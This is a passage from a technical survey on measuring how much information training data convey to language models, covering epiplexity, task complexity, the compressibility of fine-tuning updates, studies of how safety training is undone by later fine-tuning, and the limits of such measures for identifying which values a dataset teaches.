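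In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues reported results for networks with 100 million parameters, trained on 2 billion tokens of text or images. The code length per token was 10 to 100 times shorter than with prequential coding. The full code was under 4 bits per parameter, or less than 50 megabytes, whereas the prequential code was longer than the uncompressed weights. Larger networks needed fewer bits to reach the same loss, even with about a hundred times as many parameters. If this also holds for fine-tuning, a larger starting model might need fewer bits to learn the same behaviour.

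The code length never falls during training, so if a network learns something early and later loses it, the bits stay in the total. This is a drawback for measuring value transmission, which requires the change to last.

### Cellular automata and chess

Finzi and colleagues tested the measure on elementary cellular automata, in which a row of cells, each 0 or 1, changes in steps. A cell's next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours, so there are 256 possible rules. They trained transformers to predict the state of a 64-cell row 48 steps later from its starting state. For each rule, they estimated the conditional epiplexity of 100 million tokens.

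| Rule | Behaviour | What training did | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Loss fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Loss did not fall | Low | High |
| 54 | Complex, with moving patterns | Loss kept falling slowly | High | Medium |

The three programs that generate the data are almost the same length and require the same amount of computation, so neither factor could explain the difference.

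More computation can also reduce epiplexity. In another experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly and others wrote out intermediate rows first. On small budgets, the direct models gave the shorter description, and their epiplexity rose as they apparently learned more shortcuts for predicting how patterns move and collide. Above a certain budget, the models that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly gave the shorter description, probably because they learned to apply the simple rule step by step, and the epiplexity dropped. Likewise, a weak starting model might need to learn many separate lessons from a set of ethical decisions, while a stronger one could derive the decisions from a single principle. The dataset would then have lower epiplexity for the stronger model.

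A learner may also have to extract more than the data's author put in. Finzi and colleagues generated sequences of 512 symbols from random tables of transition probabilities and showed the model each table with varying amounts hidden. Epiplexity was highest when they hid some of the table but not all, because the model then had to learn both to use the visible entries and to infer the missing ones from the sequence. Demonstrations that state some principles and leave others implicit could have the same effect, though nobody has tested this.

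The chess experiment tested the effect of data order. Finzi and colleagues took games from the website Lichess and formatted each in two ways, with the moves either before or after the final board. The Shannon information is the same either way. Working out the board from the moves is mechanical, but predicting the moves from the final board requires some understanding of how the position could have arisen. At larger compute budgets, the board-first version had both higher epiplexity and higher time-bounded entropy, but at small budgets the difference disappeared.

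They then fine-tuned a 10-million-parameter model of each kind on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The two models were about equally accurate on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first model was significantly more accurate at judging which side was ahead, and by how much, on a nine-step scale.

This fits the hypothesis that models learn more transferable structure from high-epiplexity data, but the task format may explain part of the result. In the evaluation task, the model reads a board and then predicts what comes next, as in board-first training. The puzzles consist of moves, which should have favoured the moves-first model, so the tie on that task is some evidence that the board-first model had learned something more general. The two explanations are hard to separate with one pair of models and two tasks.

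### Text, chess and images

Finzi and colleagues used requential coding to compare natural data, with 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale images. The compute budget was $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and the largest networks had 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess and then images. The images contained the most information in total, but over 99% of it was time-bounded entropy, mostly the unpredictable values of individual pixels. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of its total information.

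This ranking could help explain why models pretrained on text can adapt to many other tasks, but three datasets are too few to test the explanation. The result also depends on how the data are encoded. When Finzi and colleagues extrapolated from published scaling laws to a trillion tokens, replacing raw pixels with learned image tokens greatly increased the estimated epiplexity of images.

The scaling laws also suggest how epiplexity grows with the amount of data. If loss falls with the number of training tokens as a power law with exponent $\beta$, the most that a learner with unlimited compute can extract from $\mathcal{D}$ tokens is proportional to $\mathcal{D}^{1-\beta}$. A published estimate of $\beta$ for text is about 0.28, so doubling the data would raise this maximum by about 65%.

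### Selecting pretraining data

If high-epiplexity data teach more reusable structure, developers could use the measure to choose training data. Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence in earlier experiments with Adaptive Data Optimization (ADO), a method that samples more from the parts of a dataset where the loss is falling fastest. The experiments trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 125 billion tokens of the Pile, a collection of text from many sources. ADO gave higher estimated epiplexity than ordinary sampling, better results on seven tasks and better predictions on two other text collections. Finzi and colleagues regard these results as support for the measure because ADO was not designed to raise epiplexity.

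Later work makes that support look weaker. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on only the Pile's largest part, a set of web pages that makes up 41% of its tokens. This model did better than one trained with ADO. They could also predict the performance of different selection methods from how much each sampled from those web pages. ADO's advantage on the Pile may therefore come from choosing more web text.

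Su and colleagues also tested the link between epiplexity and performance directly. They trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of the Pile's five largest parts and found that a part's estimated epiplexity correlated at 0.88 with average accuracy on seven tasks. With only five points, this correlation just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance ($p = 0.05$).

They then designed a selection method, EpiSelect, around the measure. Neither of the existing estimators provides a cheap signal for each batch that gradient descent can optimise, as *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out. EpiSelect instead forecasts the loss. During training, it repeatedly fits a curve to the loss on each source of text,

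$$\hat{L}(n) = \epsilon + b\,n^{-\alpha},$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens from that source so far and $\epsilon$ is the loss that no amount of data would remove. If the sources don't affect one another, the expected gain in epiplexity from one more token is $\alpha(\hat{L} - \epsilon)$. The gain is close to zero for noise, where the model has nothing to learn, and for easy text it has already mastered. The full version also estimates how much training on one source helps with another. EpiSelect then samples more often from sources with a higher expected gain.

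To avoid the problem with the Pile, Su and colleagues evaluated the method on the Common Pile, a more balanced collection of 30 sources. They trained every model on 15 billion tokens and averaged accuracy over ten tasks and three runs.

| Selection method | 124 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 42.2% |
| ADO | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| EpiSelect | 39.5% | 43.3% |

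At the smaller size, EpiSelect and ADO are effectively tied. At the larger size, EpiSelect leads by half a point, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.2 points between runs. EpiSelect maximises a forecast at each step, but Su and colleagues have not proved that this maximises epiplexity over the whole run. Only one of the ten tasks, BBQ, relates to values. It tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. The larger model scored 33.4% on it with EpiSelect and 32.3% without selection, about what guessing among three answers would give.

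Su and colleagues also trained one GPT-2 model to write text that would raise the epiplexity of another's training data. Fine-tuning on this text raised the second model's average score on a set of language tasks from 73.9 to 76.7, but text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised it to 76.0. They describe the differences between generators as small compared with the variation between runs.

Epiplexity seems better for comparing very different data sources than for choosing between similar ones. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) estimated the epiplexity of data from 26 programs that generate synthetic pretraining sequences. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to produce models that predicted text better after fine-tuning (absolute rank correlation 0.64), while time-bounded entropy barely predicted performance. But many of the programs came from automated searches for better training data, and in two of three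 searches, an early program had higher epiplexity than the final one but gave worse results. Developers choosing between versions of an alignment dataset would usually face this harder comparison, because the versions would be similar.

### Structure that a task does not need

As Finzi and colleagues acknowledge, high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on any particular task. Li (2026) built two artificial datasets to demonstrate this in *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance*. In dataset A, most of each sequence followed an elaborate repeating pattern, and only 10% of the sequences contained a reliable clue to a hidden label. Dataset B had simpler patterns, and 95% of its sequences contained the clue.

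Li pretrained a small transformer on each dataset, then trained a classifier to predict the label from the transformer's internal representations. The test sequences had altered background patterns but the same kind of clue. In all three runs, dataset A scored higher on a measure of total structure, but in two of the three, the model trained on dataset B was more accurate on the test.

This experiment used the lowest validation loss as its measure, not epiplexity. Low loss is closer to low time-bounded entropy, which a dataset can have without much structure, as the alternating pattern does. The experiment therefore doesn't show that epiplexity would have ranked the two datasets wrongly. Li's underlying argument is more general, because any score for total structure counts regularities that a given task doesn't use.

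Alignment data probably resemble dataset A. Every response contains vocabulary, formatting and factual content, but only an occasional one involves a choice between candour and tact. Adding difficult programming questions could raise the epiplexity of such a dataset without teaching the model anything about that choice.

### Epiplexity given a pretrained model

Apart from the GPT-2 experiment, all the estimates so far are for networks that started from random weights, which makes them a poor guide to alignment data. A network trained from scratch on 10,000 demonstrations would mostly learn English, but a developer needs to know what the data add to a model that already knows English and much else.

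Finzi and colleagues define a version of epiplexity for this purpose, $S_T(X \mid m)$, in which the program can use a pretrained model $m$ whose length isn't counted. They suggest it could identify which additional data would be most useful to a pretrained language model, but they say this is not a focus of their paper and report no such measurements.

Nobody appears to have published an epiplexity estimate for preference pairs or for demonstrations meant to teach values. The closest work studies models that generate their own training data, and it concerns their capabilities rather than which considerations they prioritize. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) estimated epiplexity for programming problems and solutions produced by Qwen models. They argue that such a system keeps improving only if the learnable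 information in its data increases from one round to the next. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proposes a related score that compares each round of self-training with the previous one, so its reference point is an already trained model.

Requential coding could provide an estimate for alignment data. The student and teacher would both begin as copies of the starting model, and the teacher would then train on the data. Qiu and colleagues allow the teacher to change in any way between steps, so it could learn from demonstrations or, with DPO, preference pairs. This would avoid EDL's difficulty with preference training, because the bits would measure how the model's own responses change rather than how well it predicts labels.

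Small changes would be hard to measure rigorously. Training on 1,000 preference pairs in batches of ten takes 100 updates, over which the fixed term in the bound totals 521 bits, whatever the model learns, while the EDL of Alice's 1,000 pairs in the previous section was 200 bits. A researcher could add up only the divergences, but the sum would no longer be the length of an actual code. It would also include every change in style, such as longer responses, and rare conflicts between values would add little to it, as with EDL.

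## How short a message can install a behaviour

EDL and epiplexity measure how many bits a learner takes from a dataset. Researchers have also looked for the fewest bits that make a given model behave in a given way. A few thousand bits are enough for some tasks, mostly because the model acquired the underlying ability in pretraining. The number depends heavily on the starting model, which limits what any score computed from the data alone can predict.

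### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on only 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, with no preference training. Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as equal to or better than GPT-4 on 43% of 300 test prompts. It also tended to beat a copy of LLaMa trained on the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. The researchers used these results to propose the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

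Only 13 of the demonstrations concerned safety. In these, the response declined all or part of a toxic or malicious request and explained why. The trained model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. The test is too small to show much about values, and it had no comparison model trained without the 13 examples.

Zhou and colleagues found that perplexity did not correlate with the quality of the model's responses, and they chose by hand which version of the model to keep. This matters for any measure based on code length, because perplexity is two to the power of the average bits per token.

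The main criticism came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose as a power of the number of examples, with no early plateau. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling.

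Raghavendra and colleagues also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and tested it on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems. It solved 14.7% of them, while a copy trained on 1,000 mathematics examples solved 46.5%. Yet GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. Evaluations like the one in *LIMA* may therefore have rewarded style. Raghavendra and colleagues call *LIMA*'s hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

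The two sides disagreed partly over definitions, since nobody had specified how much training counts as superficial. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that earlier studies showed that superficial methods work to some degree but did not assess how much of alignment is superficial.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace the disputed words with a program length. A task $T$ consists of inputs, drawn from some distribution, and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$ on average:

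$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{|P| : \text{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}.$$

The conditional form lets the program use a model with weights $\theta$, whose length doesn't count:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{|P| : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The first quantity minus the second is the information the model contains about the task. A program that solves 90% of grade-school problems from scratch would need to parse English and plan a calculation, so it would presumably be very long. If the program can use a pretrained model, it may only need to show the model what kind of answer to give.

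In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks are complex by themselves but simple given a pretrained model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled way to decide how short a program must be to count as short, or how high a score must be to count as good, so they report the whole trade-off between length and score. This accommodates Raghavendra and colleagues' criticism, because the last few points of accuracy can require far more information than the first fifty.

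Task complexity is uncomputable, like the Kolmogorov complexity it generalises, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper bound on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues construct such programs in three ways.

| What the program contains | What it does | Where it gave the best results |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed training data | Decodes a batch with the model, trains the model on it, and repeats | Medium lengths |
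| Adapter weights | Adds a trained LoRA adapter to the model | Longest programs |
| A compressed prompt | Puts worked examples, and sometimes a task description, before each question | Shortest programs |

The first method turns prequential coding into a program. The program must contain everything it trains on, so it has to transmit more than Alice did in the EDL example, where Bob already had the prompts. The count includes the Python script but not standard libraries or the computation used to find the program.

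### A few hundred bits of instruction

The experiments used pretrained versions of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B. On GSM8K, these models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%.

Most of those bits are computer code. The script takes 3,704 bits in a program with a prompt and 2,832 in one with training data, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for the examples or instructions. That is too little to teach arithmetic, so the program must have elicited an ability the model already had. Gaining another six points, to reach 78.4%, took a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long.

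Instruction following needed more information than GSM8K. It was measured with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows rules that a computer can check, such as writing only in lowercase. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model needed about $2.5 \times 10^7$ bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best IFEval score of 68.5%, compared with $5 \times 10^6$ bits for its best score on GSM8K. After the Allen Institute's post-training, the same model gained little from programs longer than $10^4$ bits.

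Post-training therefore seems to move information from the message into the model. The 45 billion tokens used for post-training included training data for both GSM8K and IFEval, so the drop in program length may partly reflect direct practice on these tests.

All these lengths are upper bounds, since a shorter program may exist for any of the scores. A gap between two models could also arise because the search worked better for one of them. No one can yet measure how much information a model contains about a task, because that would require a good estimate of the length of the shortest program that works without the model.

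None of the tasks tests values. The definition could cover them if, for example, the inputs were value-laden prompts and the score were the share of choices that favour candour over tact, but nobody appears to have tried this. A capable model might need only one sentence of instruction to favour candour, perhaps fifty bits after compression. But the instruction would stop working once removed from the prompt, so it would not count as value transmission.

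Task complexity is also a property of a behaviour and a model, and a dataset is only one way to produce the behaviour. If a sentence and 10,000 demonstrations have the same effect on a model's choices, the complexity is at most the length of the program that contains the sentence. The model may learn something else from the remaining bits in the demonstrations, or nothing.

### The behavioural rate of a trained update

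David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, start from a finished training run and measure how small a file can hold what the model learned. They train a LoRA adapter, compress it to various sizes, load each version back into the unchanged starting model and test the result. If $L_0$ is the starting model's loss on held-out data, $L_{\text{raw}}$ the loss with the full adapter and $L_r$ the loss with a version compressed to $r$ bits per value, the retained gain is

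$$\text{Retain}(r) = \frac{L_0 - L_r}{L_0 - L_{\text{raw}}}.$$

The behavioural rate is the smallest tested $r$ at which the compressed adapter keeps at least 90% of the loss reduction from fine-tuning. For example, if fine-tuning lowers the loss from 1.2 to 1.0 bits per token, a compressed adapter passes with a loss of 1.02 or less.

The models had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. At rates of one bit per value and above, the compression method rounds the adapter's numbers to a few levels, row by row. At lower rates, it also deletes some of the adapter's 16 directions, the independent components that add up to the update. The reported size is the size of the actual file, including everything needed to decode it.

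An adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million values, so at 0.41 bits per value it takes up about 2 megabytes. This is thousands of times longer than the GSM8K program of 4,358 bits. The two figures measure different things, because the compressed adapter has to preserve one particular update, while the program could use any method that worked. A training set can be a shorter description of an update than the compressed update. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this point about BitDelta, which stores fine-tuning changes at one bit per parameter. BitDelta would need $3 \times 10^9$ bits for SmolLM3, whereas their entire GSM8K training set takes $3 \times 10^7$.

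### The same data in different models

David and colleagues measured the rates of the same three datasets in seven starting models. Tagging figures in financial reports had the lowest rate in six of them, but in Qwen2.5-7B mathematics had a lower rate. Preserving 90% of the gain from the mathematics data took 0.41 bits per value in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.03 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative specialised in mathematics. Because the threshold is a share of the gain, a small gain does not necessarily take fewer bits to preserve.

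The amount of information in the data did not determine the behavioural rate either. The researchers taught models to associate 128 items with sixteen possible labels, where a random choice of label contains 4 bits. They used five sources of labels, which varied in the number of independent choices that determined the labels, from a single one (4 bits) to one for each item (512 bits). A prequential code, the kind that EDL uses, ranked the five sources correctly, with estimates 1.1 to 3.5 times their true size. The behavioural rates did not follow that order. This supports prequential coding as a measure of how much information the data contain, but we can't tell from an accurate measure how large an update the model needs.

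The distance between two sets of weights was an even poorer guide. On Mistral-7B, David and colleagues compared two compressed versions of the same adapter, both close to one bit per value. The version with a relative weight error of 0.54 kept 3% of the gain on GSM8K, while the version with an error of 0.56 kept 86%. The first version achieved its lower error partly by deleting rows of small numbers that strongly affected the model's behaviour.

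Part of an update can be harmful. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics questions paired with correct final answers but explanations taken from other questions. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then deleted half of the adapter's directions and rounded the rest to one bit per value, and accuracy rose to 82.9%, above the starting model. Just shrinking the update produced much of this recovery. A larger update, or one that takes more bits to store, therefore doesn't show that a model has learned more of what the developer wanted.

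These rates depend on the compression method, and a better method might change them. The wider set of experiments includes adapters trained on the preference dataset HH-RLHF, but these were also judged by how well the model predicts held-out text. A compressed adapter could keep 90% of the improvement in prediction and still lose a rare but important refusal.

### Why alignment training comes undone

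If alignment training adds little information to a model, further training might easily remove it. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain this in terms of compression. They treat the model as a compressor whose limited capacity is shared between a huge pretraining dataset and a small alignment dataset. When new training disturbs the model, the model tends to preserve its compression of the larger dataset at the expense of the smaller. They call this elasticity, by analogy with a stretched spring.

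Their theorem states that if the pretraining data are $k$ times as large as the alignment data, adding a little new data changes the compression of the alignment data about $k$ times as fast as that of the pretraining data. With a trillion pretraining tokens and a billion alignment tokens, $k$ would be 1,000.

The theorem is weaker support than it looks. It describes a model trained on a mixture of all the data, whereas developers train on pretraining data, alignment data and new data in sequence. It also assumes that every dataset has the same heavy-tailed distribution of probabilities, which Ji and colleagues list as its main limitation. The sign is a problem too, because the theorem concerns a constant minus the code length, and this quantity rises for both datasets in the proof. Taken literally, that means both become easier to encode, which is the opposite of forgetting.

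The experiments are better evidence. In the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each. They collected responses from every copy, then trained earlier copies on the responses of later ones and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by a tiny margin (0.1719 against 0.1721). The lower loss might mean that the model reverts more easily, as they conclude, or just that the earlier copies' responses are easier to predict.

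The second experiment measured behaviour. Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B were trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers to dangerous questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative examples. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster, and the decline slowed as the models approached their pretrained behaviour. Scores fell more steeply for larger models and for models with more pretraining. With film reviews, the pattern also appeared when the negative training used DPO and when the negative examples came first.

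Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reproduced the rapid reversal with Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B. They also found that models that had learned to give harmful advice stopped doing so after a few steps of training on good advice, so the effect isn't limited to removing good behaviour.

They also trained models to refuse the same harmful requests with four sets of responses, ranging from one fixed sentence to answers rewritten in ten styles. The less varied the refusals, the faster safety declined during later training, even when that training used ordinary instructions unrelated to safety.

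Another of their results complicates the explanation from compression. After models' safety had fallen back to its original level, they measured how well the models still predicted the safe responses from the first stage. In one run of Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of these responses was −1.38 before any safety training and −1.04 after 1,024 steps of safety training followed by enough unsafe training to cancel the change in behaviour. The safe responses therefore still had a shorter code than before safety training. These models also relearned safe behaviour faster than models that had received less safety training. A pull towards the pretraining data cannot by itself explain either result.

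A model can retain many of the bits it absorbed from alignment data but stop behaving as that data trained it to. A measure of extracted information such as code length would then suggest that the training had lasted, even though a test of the model's choices would show that it had not.

### Scores computed from the data alone

A score that depends only on the dataset is the same for every model, so it cannot rank mathematics and financial tagging correctly for all of them. Mathematics had a lower rate than financial tagging on Qwen2.5-7B but a higher rate on six others. The rate for mathematics was 0.41 bits per value on one model and 1.03 on another, so any single prediction must be wrong by at least 0.31 bits per value for one of the two.

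Such a score can still be a fair guide on average. David and colleagues tried 46 ways to predict the behavioural rate in held-out models. The best predictor was how much a dataset's rows repeated each other, which they measured with zlib, an ordinary file compressor, without using a model. Its typical error was 0.152 bits per value, compared with 0.239 for a simple average. Features of the data also matter within a single model. In Mistral-7B, mathematics data with more distinct source problems tended to have a higher rate. Similarly, more varied refusals lasted longer in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

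A prediction has to account for the starting model to get the reversals right, but doing so does not guarantee that it will be accurate. David and colleagues computed a statistic from the gradients, which are the changes each example would make to the model, measured before training begins. Its rank correlation with the behavioural rate was 0.92 on Mistral-7B and 0.59 on Qwen2.5-7B. When they fixed their choice of gradient statistic in advance and tested it on new sets of data and models, the correlations were −0.1, −0.4 and 0.1. They could estimate the rate well from the trained adapter by checking how far they could shrink it before it lost its effect, but a developer can only do this after paying for the training run.

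*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the elasticity account to individual training samples. Its gradient-based selection is also model-specific, because the same sample produces different gradients in different models.

EDL takes the starting model into account, as does epiplexity given a pretrained model, but sophistication and ordinary epiplexity do not. This could matter a great deal for alignment data, since one developer may start with a freshly pretrained model and another with one that has already had extensive alignment training. Testing the starting model's behaviour would not fully capture this difference. Huang and colleagues compared models that were equally safe when retraining began, and those with more earlier safety training learned faster from the same data.

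## Why an amount of information does not say which value was taught

Even a measure that fully accounted for the starting model could fail to show which way an alignment dataset changes the model, which is the most important fact about the dataset. Data that teach a model to put candour above tact can contain exactly as many bits as data that teach the reverse.

### Swapping the winner in every pair

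Suppose each preference pair has a more candid response and a more tactful one, and annotators choose the candid one 80% of the time. Swapping the winner and loser in every pair produces a dataset in which the tactful response wins 80% of the time.

The two datasets have the same V-information if the predictive family $\mathcal{V}$ is closed under swapping. For every predictor $f$ in such a family, there is another that exchanges the probabilities $f$ gives to the two responses. Fine-tuned classifiers normally meet this condition, because exchanging the weights of their two outputs exchanges the probabilities. If $\bar{Y}$ is the swapped label, then

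$$\inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](\bar{Y})\big] = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big],$$

since whatever code length $f$ achieves on one dataset, its counterpart achieves on the other. The same holds when the input is blank, so neither entropy changes, and neither does the difference between them. The argument also covers the conditional form that Hewitt and colleagues defined, so conditioning on a feature such as length would not reveal the direction either.

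Kolmogorov complexity also stays the same, up to a constant. A classifier that starts from random weights should, on average, have the same loss curve on both datasets, and so the same EDL.

Training responds very differently to the two datasets. At the first step of DPO, swapping a pair reverses the direction of its gradient and leaves the size unchanged. The effect on behaviour can be large, as in Blank and colleagues' experiment on sycophantic agreement, but it can also be small. *The Value Axis* (2026) swapped chosen and rejected responses to train ten models to avoid a word instead of preferring it. It then used a signal inside each model to measure how highly the model valued several options. The avoided word came last in 27.3% of cases, up from 21.9%.

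### What a pretrained model changes

A pretrained model already favours some answers, so a label and its swapped version can take different numbers of bits to encode. If the model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.9, the label takes 0.15 bits and the swapped label takes 3.32 bits.

This can make a large difference to EDL. Suppose a dataset of 1,000 pairs always agrees with the model's initial leaning, and the loss falls linearly over one pass to 0.01 bits per label. The EDL is then about 70 bits. If the loss on the swapped dataset falls linearly to the same level, the EDL is about 1,650 bits.

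A higher score shows only that the data conflict with the model's current behavior. Data that teach refusal would score high for a model that helps users commit fraud, but data that teach a model to help with fraud would score just as high for one that refuses. A developer could score a dataset and its swapped version to find out which one better matches the model's current behavior, but would still need to know whether that behavior is right.

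Starting models differ in what they favour, and preference training may not remove the difference. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the same preference pairs and settings. They had each model score single words as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama model ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than the Gemma model did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower.

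With about 77,000 training pairs, the gap narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Mitigating the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and the other two. Ranking single words is a narrow test of values, but the two models did end up with different preferences after training on the same data.

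### Preferences and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner cannot work out the intended value by looking for the simplest explanation of people's choices. They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, which gives the person's action in every situation. Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because some planner would produce that policy from it.

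Their argument against simplicity uses Kolmogorov complexity:

1. Applying $p$ to $R$ takes only a short program, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Short programs can also turn the policy into absurd pairs that fit. One combines a planner that ignores the reward and always produces this policy with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
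3. These absurd pairs are therefore within a constant of the lowest possible complexity.
4. A realistic pair must also specify how far each action departs from what the person wants, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects the price they will pay. This takes extra bits, so the search for simplicity favours the absurd pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the last step with informal arguments and call it a conjecture. The whole argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could give the realistic pair a very short code.

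A related result does not need the last step. If the pair $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does a pair with the reward $-R$ and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The two negations add only a constant to the complexity. The Bradley–Terry model has the same ambiguity, because with a sensitivity parameter $\beta$,

$$\sigma\big(\beta(r_1 - r_2)\big) = \sigma\big((-\beta)(-r_1 + r_2)\big).$$

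Annotators who choose candour 80% of the time may value candour and sometimes make mistakes, or value tact and usually make mistakes. The second explanation is implausible, but neither the labels nor a preference for simpler explanations rules it out. Developers rule it out by assuming that $\beta$ is positive.

Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that penalise running time. The absurd pairs can run almost as fast as the policy itself, so the problem remains. This suggests that a time limit like the one in epiplexity would not solve it either.

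A model that only imitates people does not need to distinguish what they want from the mistakes they make. The distinction matters when a developer wants the model to outperform its annotators, or when the model encounters situations the data don't cover.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about rewards or planners that it cannot get from observation. People must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

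Looking inside the decision process might help too. In one of their examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. She calls either way. If we could see that she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, we could conclude that she wants the money. But to see this, we would have to know what the quantities in her reasoning stand for.

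### Which rewards different kinds of data can identify

Behaviour reveals much more when combined with an assumption about how people make mistakes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows what an unlimited supply of several kinds of data could reveal about a reward function, assuming the learner knows the process that generated the data.

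| Data | What remains unknown about the reward |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Anything that leaves the best actions the same |
| Demonstrations in which costlier mistakes are rarer | How reward is divided over time and among an action's possible outcomes, and any reward in situations the person cannot reach |
| Error-free comparisons between parts of action sequences | At least its scale, and in some environments everything except the order and signs of its values |
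| The same comparisons, with errors that become rarer as the difference grows | Only the reward for steps that cannot occur |

Comparisons with errors reveal more than perfect ones because the error rate shows how much better one option is. If annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta = 1$ puts the differences in reward at 1.39 and 0.41. Perfect annotators would make the same choice every time, which reveals only the order of the options. The advantage depends on the errors following the assumed pattern, and Skalse and colleagues say it disappears for many other kinds of error.

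A reward that fits the training environment may also be badly wrong elsewhere. Suppose an assistant warns users about a risk, and half are grateful while half are upset. Demonstrations might reveal that a warning has an average reward of 1, but not whether the reward is 1 in both cases or 11 with grateful users and −9 with upset ones. If the assistant later meets only users who get upset, the learned reward for a warning there could have any value and still fit the data. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for rewards that depend on an action's outcome.

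Combining two data sources narrows down the reward further than either does alone if they leave different questions about it unanswered. But within a single environment, most sources appear to leave similar questions unanswered, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. They leave to future work how much information a dataset of limited size contains about a reward.

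### The Deep Value Benchmark

When a value and a surface feature explain the same choices equally well, a model has to rely on its own inclinations to decide between them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests what language models do in this case. The model sees a series of choices by one user between two AI tools. For example, the user might always choose a tool that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that promotes justice and uses informal language. The test question swaps the styles, so the model must predict whether the user would choose harm avoidance with informal language or justice with formal language.

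In the examples, the value and the style each predict every choice. If the options are in random order, either one provides 1 bit about the user's choice, and a predictor that has one gains nothing from the other.

The benchmark uses eleven values, six from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and five from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Crowdworkers helped select 20 surface preferences that seemed shallow, neutral and widely applicable. The nine models came from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 families.

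On average, the models followed the value in 30% of test questions and the surface feature in the rest. Every model was below 50%. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, while telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%. The rate was about the same with 40 examples in the prompt as with the smallest number. This is expected because further examples of the same kind contain no evidence about which explanation is right.

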